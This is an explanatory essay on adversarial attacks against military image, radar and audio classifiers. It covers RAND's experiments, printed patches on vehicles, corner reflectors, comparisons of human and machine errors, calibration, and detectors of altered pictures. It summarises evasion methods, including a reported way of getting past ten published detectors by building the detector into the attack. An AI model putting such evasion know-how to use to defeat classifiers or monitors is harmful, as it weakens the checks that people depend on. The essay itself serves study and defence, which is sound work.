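RAND's study, from about 2022, is the most useful attempt to work out what this means for war. Zhang and colleagues first examined how much an attacker has to know. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with Goodfellow's formula. Before the attack, the network labelled 73 percent of pictures correctly. An attacker without a copy of the network had to train a stand-in, compute the changes on that, and rely on them to fool the original too.

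| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the training pictures | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| Both, but not the trained settings | 10% |
| A complete copy | 8% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent, so secrecy preserved very little accuracy. But the attackers in this test could alter every pixel, and the researchers suspect that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that even the uninformed attacker trained a stand-in model much like the target. When they blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a side with different cameras, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent. We can only guess whether a real army's pictures would differ more than that.

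In the second experiment, the team fixed printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove around a remote property. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of all three detectors (programs that locate objects as well as label them). In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet they could make a detector detect the Jeep as two objects, but above about that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the detectors found the Jeep as usual. One detector, trained on satellite pictures of built-up areas, often labeled the Jeep a building even with no patch, because the desert was unlike its training data.

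Surveillance aircraft fly much higher and often photograph targets from the side, so RAND estimates that a useful patch might have to be the size of a football field, which would rule it out for anything that moves. But the estimate depends on the camera, because a long lens at 25,000 feet could show a small patch as clearly as a cheap lens does at 100 feet. More importantly, the detectors could still find the Jeep in pictures too coarse to show the pattern. A force with a sharper camera can therefore run its software on both the full picture and a shrunken copy, as RAND recommends, and a patch would have to work at every scale.

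The study's argument about video is weaker because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the researchers state. If a patch worked in 99 percent of frames, the software would still identify the vehicle in one frame in 100, which under this assumption means once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

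RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the US military less than academic work implies, and that cheaper tricks would usually work better. That seems right for the systems RAND tested, but RAND warns that success rates vary from model to model. In its scenario, people check only what the software has flagged, so they could catch a decoy that fooled the software but would not see a launcher that a patch had hidden from it.

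### Printed patterns in 2026

Later tests of printed patterns seen from the air gave conflicting results about how well they work. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes attacks on YOLOv3, an older detector, made with full knowledge of it. The patterns were printed either on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof or on long strips on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in digital tests, lowering the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.5 percent on average, but the roof sheet worked best in physical tests, lowering the score by 66 to 80 percent.

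That is a real physical effect, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed car. Suppose the car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. The patched car would score between about 0.18 and 0.31, so the detector would miss it. Its operators could detect the car again by lowering the threshold to 0.15, if they could tolerate the extra false alarms.

Shrestha and colleagues set stricter limits on the attacker, allowing only colours they had measured from a particular printer. They tested the resulting patches on 13 combinations of model and settings, and compared every patch with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The computed pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector in simulation. It did better against some segmentation models, which label each pixel.

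When they printed and photographed the decals, they detected no effect. But the test was too small to rule out success rates of 13.3 percent or less, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the printed decals may have worked as well as predicted or not at all. The earlier physical tests they review had mixed results. One team fooled an overhead detector with patches on cars, while another found the attack much harder than expected.

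If a plain control sheet on the roof causes most of an adversarial patch's effect, part of what researchers have counted as an adversarial attack is camouflage, which can also hinder a human observer. Studies without such a control may have overstated how much of the weakness is specific to machines.

### Radar, sound and several sensors at once

A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern in coloured ink would mostly vanish from its picture. Fooling radar takes different tricks. Zhang and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors to vehicles in radar images. Corner reflectors are cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. The team gave the software a single score from 0 to 100 for finding each vehicle and naming it correctly.

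The score fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining brought the score back to 56. Nobody tested a real reflector outdoors, so these figures are weaker evidence than the Jeep example. A real reflector would also have a drawback for the attacker, because a radar analyst would recognize the bright spot as a sign of something man-made.

An enemy with a suitable transmitter could even insert false objects into a radar image. RAND points out that this could fool both the software and the analyst, so the enemy would have no reason to use a signal that fooled only the software. This supports the "humans also err" argument, because the weakness lies in the radar and would also affect a person reading the same image.

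Sound gave the opposite result. The team took Mandarin recordings from a public collection and tested how well software could identify the speakers:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is slightly biased against the computed noise, which its inventors designed to fool transcription software. But the most damaging change, reducing the sampling rate, required no knowledge of the model, and a 10 percent reduction did significant harm without a listener noticing. A weakness that only machines have can therefore be very easy to exploit.

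Combining sensors should make a classifier harder to fool, as R. V. Jones argued for human observers, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar and a reflector doesn't affect a microphone. But the software has to combine the readings sensibly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no enemy was involved. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. A simple majority vote among the sensors might not have saved her, because two of the three systems failed together.

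### How much do defences help?

The main defence against computed changes is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program looks for a small change that raises the loss, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly.

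Classifiers of photographs are harder to defend. Crawford and colleagues give an accuracy of 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Stronger defences exist, but the figure gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost, since an ordinary network gets about 95 percent right on the same kind of pictures when nobody is attacking. The defence broke down once the attacker could make changes of about 32 steps, and most successful attacks then manipulated the features that the network relied on.

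Two other defenses did poorly in RAND's tests. One was to train several networks on separate shares of the data, use one, and keep the rest in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. With three networks, each trained on a third of the pictures, each scored 10 to 12 percent under attack, while a single network trained on all the data scored 18 percent under the same attack. The other defense was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before classification. This made the attacks much less effective, but it reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 percent.

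Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, which is usually small and spread over the whole picture. The 61.6 percent figure doesn't show how a classifier would handle a tank under an unfamiliar cover or a Marine in a box, because neither is a small change to a familiar picture.

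## Do people and machines make the same mistakes on the same pictures?

An alteration that people barely notice might still affect them. If the same altered picture misled both a classifier and the analyst checking its labels, the analyst would add little protection. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether pictures altered to mislead classifiers also mislead people, mostly using photographs of animals and household objects rather than military equipment.

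### Altered pictures at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of a second. Flashes of random black-and-white patterns followed each photograph to limit how long the brain could process it. People pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

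The team had computed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to see on the screen.

People might do worse on an altered picture simply because the alteration lowers its quality. To check for this, the team also showed pictures with the same alteration added upside down. The upside-down alteration changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5 percent of the time, while the upright one fooled them in 57 to 89 percent of cases.

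The proper version also caused people to make slightly more mistakes than the upside-down version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to describe the same 38 people's answers, reports an increase of about 4 to 9 percentage points. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse on the proper version.

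In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to recognise. The bias was detectable only when people answered quickly.

Most of the effect disappears when people have more time. Elsayed and colleagues say that their alterations generally did not change what people saw when there was no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and these people misidentified 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. The researchers accept that alterations this large may have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see, which could explain the extra errors without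 any illusion.

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, found no effect at 300 milliseconds. Their 14 subjects, tested in a brain scanner, were right 97.5 percent of the time on unaltered pictures and 97.7 and 96.6 percent under two kinds of attack. But the task was easy, because people only had to say whether two successive pictures belonged to the same category, living or non-living. Both attacks aimed to make a network answer "gibbon", so someone who mistook a dog's face for a gibbon's would still have been right. The test was stricter for the half of the pictures that showed objects, since mistaking an object for a gibbon could lead to a wrong answer.

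A pilot who looks at a vehicle for three seconds has more than 40 times as long as the people in the 2018 experiment had. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples would fool pilots, and even weaker evidence that they would fool analysts, who can usually look again.

### Nudges that people don't notice

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. In three online experiments with almost 1,200 people, the maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy had been altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different label, and people had to say which looked more like a cat.

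With changes of just two steps, people picked the copy altered towards the label in the question, such as "cat", 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the alterations picked the matching copy 85.3 percent of the time. The human bias grew with larger alterations. People's choices also changed with the label in the question, so they were not just choosing the sharper picture.

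When the task is to choose between two pictures, d′, a measure of sensitivity, is √2 times the z-score of the proportion of correct answers. By this formula, d′ was about 0.07 for people and about 1.5 for the network, so the same alteration gave the network a signal roughly 20 times as strong.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and could still see the original object clearly. Participants could make these choices without believing that an omelette was a cat. They made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 steps.

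A bias this weak could matter when the picture is ambiguous, such as a blurred vehicle that could equally be a tank or a truck. If the bias carried over at the same strength, it would change about 2 decisions in every 100. But an enemy who cannot edit the image file would have to paint the alteration on the truck, where shadows and dirt would probably hide a difference of two brightness steps.

### Guessing the machine's answer

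People can also predict some of a classifier's mistakes, which is sometimes taken as evidence that they see what it "sees". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, altered photographs, and images of three-dimensional objects like the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. In one experiment, they didn't mention the machine and asked people which label they would pick themselves.

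People did better than chance in all eight. In the hardest version, which offered 48 labels, 88 percent of people beat chance.

That figure sounds more impressive than it is. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone who matched the machine on only 2 of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, 45 percent of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed:

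| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| The same patterns, all labels shown (two experiments) | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
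| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels more plausible. One pattern contained a bright orange curve, and a network was over 99 percent confident that it was a volcano. With random alternatives, people can reach "volcano" by ruling out labels unrelated to an orange curve. So the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead, which also fit the curve. Across ten such patterns, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 to 28.5 percent, with chance at 25 percent. People had evidently been guessing sensibly from colour and shape, without seeing anything that singled out the network's label.

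Zhou and Firestone conjecture that an alteration will tend to look to people like the thing it imitates if it is visible, works on many systems, and fools a classifier as accurate as a person. That would help defenders against the attacks that matter most in practice, because people might recognize the deception in a pattern robust enough to work outdoors. But when Dujmović and colleagues tested patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, people did worse than chance at picking the networks' label from tempting alternatives. This is evidence against the conjecture but doesn't refute it, because some of those networks, such as AlexNet, were old and far less accurate than people.

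Predicting a machine's label is also different from being fooled. Someone who guesses that a classifier will call a turtle a rifle still knows that it is a turtle. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud, which looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express that difference. If analysts can predict some of a classifier's mistakes, they should be better at catching them, so these experiments support human checking more than they undermine it.

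### What makes a comparison fair?

The dispute over labels is part of a wider problem that Firestone (2020) discusses in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but lack the motor control to hold on. Likewise, a person and a machine may behave differently only because the test restricts them in different ways.

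Firestone proposes three remedies, each with an example:

- Limit the machine like a human. When Elsayed and colleagues blurred the networks' input as the eye does, the resulting alterations had some effect on people too.
- Limit the human like a machine. People who must choose from the machine's own labels agree with it more often.
- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a certain size, and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to fail gradually, but only because the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the network, it failed suddenly too.

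Ordinary tests can also underestimate people's abilities. Researchers had created garbled speech that software recognized as commands but nobody could transcribe. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, gave people easier tasks with the same kind of sound. People could distinguish it from the same recording played backwards, finish familiar phrases, and answer simple sums. A listener who cannot transcribe a hidden command might therefore still notice that there was one.

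Some differences between people and machines remain even under fair test conditions. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people do easily but nine networks could do barely better than chance. Some researchers blamed the networks' lack of feedback connections, which are abundant in the brain. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that the task might not require such connections, so the difference may have another cause.

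Dujmović and colleagues dispute another of Firestone's explanations, that people miss some alterations only because their eyes are not sharp enough. Changing an object's colour or turning it to an odd angle can make a network mislabel it. People see those changes clearly but don't treat them as a reason to change the label.

Comparisons can also be biased in people's favour. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an exaggerated view of human ability. Heller makes a similar complaint about the idealised soldier.

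Firestone wants to know whether human and machine vision work alike. Somebody choosing who should identify targets needs to know how well each would do on the job. A pilot who could recognise a dummy given a minute will still bomb it if he has only two seconds. A fair test for this purpose would therefore keep some of the constraints that Firestone would remove, and give each side the time, sensors and possible answers it would have in use.

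By that standard, a test that shows people each picture for a fifteenth of a second is too hard, and so is one that gives a classifier image files an attacker has edited pixel by pixel.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

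$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Here the observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong labels. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of pictures (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 percent, then

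$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

In 100 pictures, each observer makes ten errors. A kappa of 0.44 means that they share five of them, whereas independent observers would share only one. For two observers of this accuracy, other values translate as follows:

| Kappa | Errors shared, out of 10 each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.45 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10 |

*LAION-C* (2025), a test of image classifiers on unusual distortions, reports error consistency between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45, in line with results from 2021. If a person and a classifier were each 90 percent accurate, they would share about a quarter of their errors at the bottom of that range and about half at the top.

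People do not fully agree with each other either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared ten people on a task about how the eye groups shapes together. Kappa between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some pairs of people therefore agreed less with each other than some classifiers agree with people, although the comparison is loose because the pictures and tasks differed.

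Kappa can mislead when one observer is much better than the other. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's kappa with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Suppose a person makes ten errors in 100 pictures and a classifier makes one, on a picture that the person also gets wrong. They agree on 91 pictures and would be expected to agree on 89.2 by chance, so kappa is only 0.17. But the person would not have caught the classifier's only mistake. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that a human check is useful unless the classifier makes a fair number of errors.

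### Are newer models' mistakes more human?

Evidence from several different tasks is so far mixed on whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, make more human-like errors than the classifiers in the older experiments. They might be expected to, because they are trained much more broadly.

*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) describes models given extra training in judging stacks of toy blocks. A group of models trained on towers agreed with people at a kappa of 0.17 on towers, but only 0.01 on pyramids. Another model, trained on pyramids, reached 0.42 on pyramids but 0.01 on towers. Any resemblance to people was mostly limited to the task used in training.

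Chart reading gave a similar result. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) measured the correlation between the errors of models and people on six tests, rather than kappa. For comparison, the researchers split the people into two halves and checked how well one half's errors predicted the other's. Every model's errors were a far worse predictor of people's errors. The models included GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.

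*AppCon-Bench* (2026) tested how well models and people judge what things are made of. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones and agreed more with people. People beat every model at matching materials when the shape or lighting changed, but most of the larger models did as well as people or better on a task with no reference picture to match. The largest model tested had only 38 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

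Machines' errors may therefore be getting somewhat more like people's as models grow, but these studies don't establish a general trend. None of them tested deception, so two observers might share half their ordinary errors and still respond quite differently to a trick an enemy designed for one of them.

### Soldiers in camouflage

Camouflage is likely to make people and machines fail on the same pictures, because a soldier who blends into the background gives any observer less to detect. *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022) followed a soldier in camouflage clothing moving through a rural scene. It found that human performance agreed closely with the probability that YOLO, a widely used detector, assigned to the soldier at each point.

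The researchers wanted a faster substitute for human observers, who take a long time to test. If a detector can predict which spots hide a soldier from people, an army can compare many more patterns and positions. The places that hid the soldier from people also tended to hide him from the software, which supports the "humans also err" argument for this kind of concealment.

But people and software could agree about which scenes are hard even if one of them missed the soldier more often in every scene. The soldier also wore ordinary camouflage, and the agreement might disappear if somebody designed a pattern specifically to evade YOLO.

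The method's reliability is still in question. In *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Duijnhouwer (2026) warns that automated evaluations of camouflage may not reflect human perception. Hogervorst, who worked on the 2022 trial, was on the thesis committee.

### Tanks, snow and Maven

In the best-known military comparison, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Project Maven's AI about 60 percent. In snow, the AI's figure fell to 30 percent. These figures come from a Bloomberg report relayed in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*.

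*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same two main figures, but for "objects" rather than tanks, and says the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts, which would help explain the trouble with snow.

Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so the 24-point gap doesn't establish that the soldiers were better than Maven at telling tanks from other vehicles. Suppose the soldiers also called 10 percent of other vehicles tanks, while Maven did so for only 2 percent. Both would then distinguish tanks about equally well, with a d′ of about 2.3, and the gap would reflect Maven's stricter threshold for calling something a tank. A threshold difference is harder to accept as the explanation for Maven's fall in snow. If nobody changed the threshold, snow must have weakened the evidence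 that Maven drew from a real tank. We have no matching figure for soldiers in snow, so we cannot tell how much of that loss was specific to the machine.

The soldiers' lead is a reason to have people check the software, but neither account mentions anyone trying to fool the soldiers or the software. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an earlier exercise, in 2020, in which a program picked out a tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice before a message went to a rocket launcher. Both were right that it was a tank, but it was a decommissioned one, and in war an enemy might leave such a tank in the open as a decoy.

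The figures date from 2024 or earlier, and Maven has changed a lot since then. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays an accuracy of about 80 percent for Maven's first algorithm, a week into its combat trials. That figure doesn't form a trend with the others, because the algorithm was labelling people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Newer figures from GZERO Media (2026) concern speed. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and Manson warns that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. If analysts now have less time for each target, their 84 percent may be as out of date as Maven's 60 percent.

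Even up-to-date totals would not show how many tanks both the soldiers and Maven would miss. Out of 100 tanks, the soldiers would miss 16 and Maven 40. Both would miss about 6 of the same tanks if their misses were independent, but 16 if Maven missed every tank that the soldiers missed.

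## Who knows better when to doubt?

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because somebody can take another look before anyone fires. The same goes for an analyst who reports "possibly a tank" instead of "a tank". A comparison of people and classifiers therefore has to cover how reliably their confidence drops when they are wrong, and whether an enemy's tricks can keep it high.

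### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the same condition for a classifier, for every confidence level p:

$$P(\text{label is right}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

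To measure how far a classifier falls short, they sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95 percent and it is right 85 percent of the time. On the other 400, its average confidence is 65 percent and it is right 60 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

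A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If half the objects in a field are decoys, a program that gives every object a 50 percent chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell tanks from decoys. A good observer also has to give real tanks higher scores than decoys, and d′ measures this ability.

Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of between 4 and 10 percent, nearly always because they were overconfident. One 110-layer network, tested on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, had an ECE of 16.5 percent. A much older five-layer design had an ECE of only 4.9 percent on the same photographs, although it got more of them wrong. They think this happens because a network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can reduce its loss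 further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent while the confidence scores got worse.

The repair, called temperature scaling, is simple. A network computes a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T, before that step. If "tank" has a raw score of 4 and "truck" has 1, softmax gives "tank" 95 percent. With T set at 2, it gives 82 percent. Dividing by T changes the confidence in the top label but never changes which label is on top. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

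Newer designs often need less correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the most accurate recent networks were also among the best calibrated. But engineers choose T using pictures like the ones they expect the network to see, and an enemy can change those pictures by covering his tanks with something new.

### Near certainty about nonsense

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a program that made random changes to a set of images, kept those that a network labelled with the highest confidence, and repeated the process. Within 200 rounds, a network trained on handwritten digits typically labelled images that looked nothing like digits as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. Zhou and Firestone later used abstract patterns of this kind to test whether people could guess a machine's labels.

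A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was about 22 percent, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99 percent. Regular patterns fooled it much more easily, reaching a median of 88 percent after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained part of the real object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The network had learned the features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, but not everything that makes something a baseball.

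Softmax contributes to this because its percentages must add up to 100 across the classifier's fixed list of labels. The score therefore measures how much better one label fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network the problem gets worse with distance. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and behaves linearly within each. If you start from some input x and keep multiplying it by a larger number α, you eventually enter a region that goes on forever. From there, the gap between the top two raw scores grows roughly in proportion to α. A gap of 2 between two labels gives a confidence of 88 percent, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8 percent. For almost every starting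 point,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \text{confidence}(\alpha x)=1$$

Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because after the scores are divided by T, an input T times as far away gets the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since these answers have high confidence.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel brightness is limited, so they also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, the collection of pictures of ten kinds of object that Ilyas and colleagues used, and measured its average confidence on other pictures. They then trained a second version to give low confidence to random noise and to the worst nearby variations of that noise. With ten labels, the lowest possible confidence is 10 percent.

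| Pictures shown | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of object | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |
| Pictures of the ten kinds, altered by an attacker | 100% | 63% |

The extra training did not reduce the network's accuracy, and it almost eliminated the network's confidence when shown noise. But it made no difference to confidence in photographs of other objects, which are the closest thing in the table to a decoy. The result for photographs matters more in war, because an enemy who can show a classifier something shaped like a tank has no reason to show it noise.

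### Passing doubtful pictures to a person

A classifier can abstain, meaning it withholds a label and passes the picture to a person. To decide when to abstain, it needs a measure of how unfamiliar the picture is. Researchers test these measures on pairs of pictures, one familiar and one unfamiliar. A grade of 100 means the unfamiliar picture always gets the higher unfamiliarity score, and 50 is chance.

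Recent measures do very well on photographs of plants and animals, but not on more specialised pictures. *SABRE* (2026) tested several on microscope images of human tissue. One fell from 97.7 on the nature photographs to 31.2 on the tissue. The simplest, which uses the classifier's top confidence score, fell from 87.9 to 29.9. Both tissue scores are well below chance, so the measures were rating ordinary tissue as stranger than the images that didn't belong. The same thing happened with all five image models tested.

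Thermal and radar pictures of vehicles also differ greatly from holiday photographs. A military classifier with a reversed measure would send ordinary tanks to analysts and label strange objects itself. *SABRE* avoids some of this by choosing among measures for each task, and it reached 76.3 on the tissue with one image model and 84.4 with a larger one. That is a real improvement, but a grade of 76 still means getting about one pair in four the wrong way round. *TASTE* (2026), which also tested blurred, rotated and deliberately attacked pictures, likewise found that success varied greatly with the type of change.

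Pictures altered by an attack can be easier to catch. *USAD* (2026) describes two statistical tests that compare a batch of pictures with a reference set. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless but slightly unfamiliar batches, the tests flagged more than 99 percent of the batches altered by a standard attack. But the experiment used tiny pictures in image files and tested them in batches, whereas an enemy who paints one truck gives the software one odd vehicle among many normal ones.

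An attacker who knows about the detector can also design around it. In 2017, the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, mostly by building the detector into the calculation that produced the attack. A detector that catches most attacks designed without regard to it has therefore passed only a first test.

Abstention also takes people's time. At Maven's reported 5,000 targets a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary pictures would send analysts about 500 pictures a day.

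Vision-language models could in principle explain their doubts in words, but Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, report that large ones still often give wrong answers with high certainty. One reason is that a single confidence score covers two kinds of failure: a model may misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly. Its confidence about the picture can also come mostly from word associations. If the question mentions a tank regiment, for example, the model may confidently answer "tank" whatever the blurred shape is.

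Their method trains a model to give separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning. To estimate how far an answer depends on the picture, the training program alters the picture and checks how much the model's output changes. The method improved both calibration and accuracy across thirteen tests, but these results don't provide a single figure for how well calibrated current models are. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) notes that researchers have often found such models overconfident but have not settled on a standard way to test them. A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, so measured calibration depends on which one a tester uses.

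### How well do people spot a lie?

In the largest body of evidence on lies, people detected them only slightly better than chance, despite their reputation for sensing when something is wrong. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They correctly identified 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies. The average d′, a measure of how well they told lies from truths, was 0.24, where 0 is chance.

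In studies that gave the same statements to experts, such as police officers and judges, and to other people, the experts were no more accurate at telling lies from truth. Across studies, the experts were somewhat more inclined to call people liars. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more true statements. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mostly in how suspicious people were and much less in how well they could tell lies from truth.

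Seeing the speaker did not help people tell lies from truth. They scored 50.5 percent with silent video, 53 percent with sound alone and 54 percent with both. Bond and DePaulo think people look for a tormented, fidgeting liar, a stereotype that honest people can also fit when they are afraid of being disbelieved.

These results apply only imperfectly to war, because the judges had no training for the task, no aids, and no chance to check what they heard, as an analyst or a staff often can. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a human checker would simply sense that a planted report was false.

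In IAI's *When to believe lies*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine outlines truth-default theory, his explanation of why people do so poorly. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and until then they don't consider whether a statement is honest. This is usually a good policy. If 2 percent of the messages a person receives are lies, believing every message is right 98 percent of the time and takes no effort. But the person then relies on the deceiver to give them a reason to doubt, and the deceiver will try not to.

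Language models can also be biased toward judging messages true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59 to 64 percent of messages true, and language models judged 67 to 99 percent true, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 didn't raise the possibility of deception unless asked about it. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

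### What a warning does

A commander can prompt doubt by warning the staff. *Inducing sensitivity to deception in order to improve decision making performance* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2002) reports a field experiment on such warnings with professionals who relied on computer data that someone might have manipulated. Traditional training did not change how much false data they caught, but a warning about data quality helped them catch more. A warning combined with training just before the task also helped, but it made them reject more good data.

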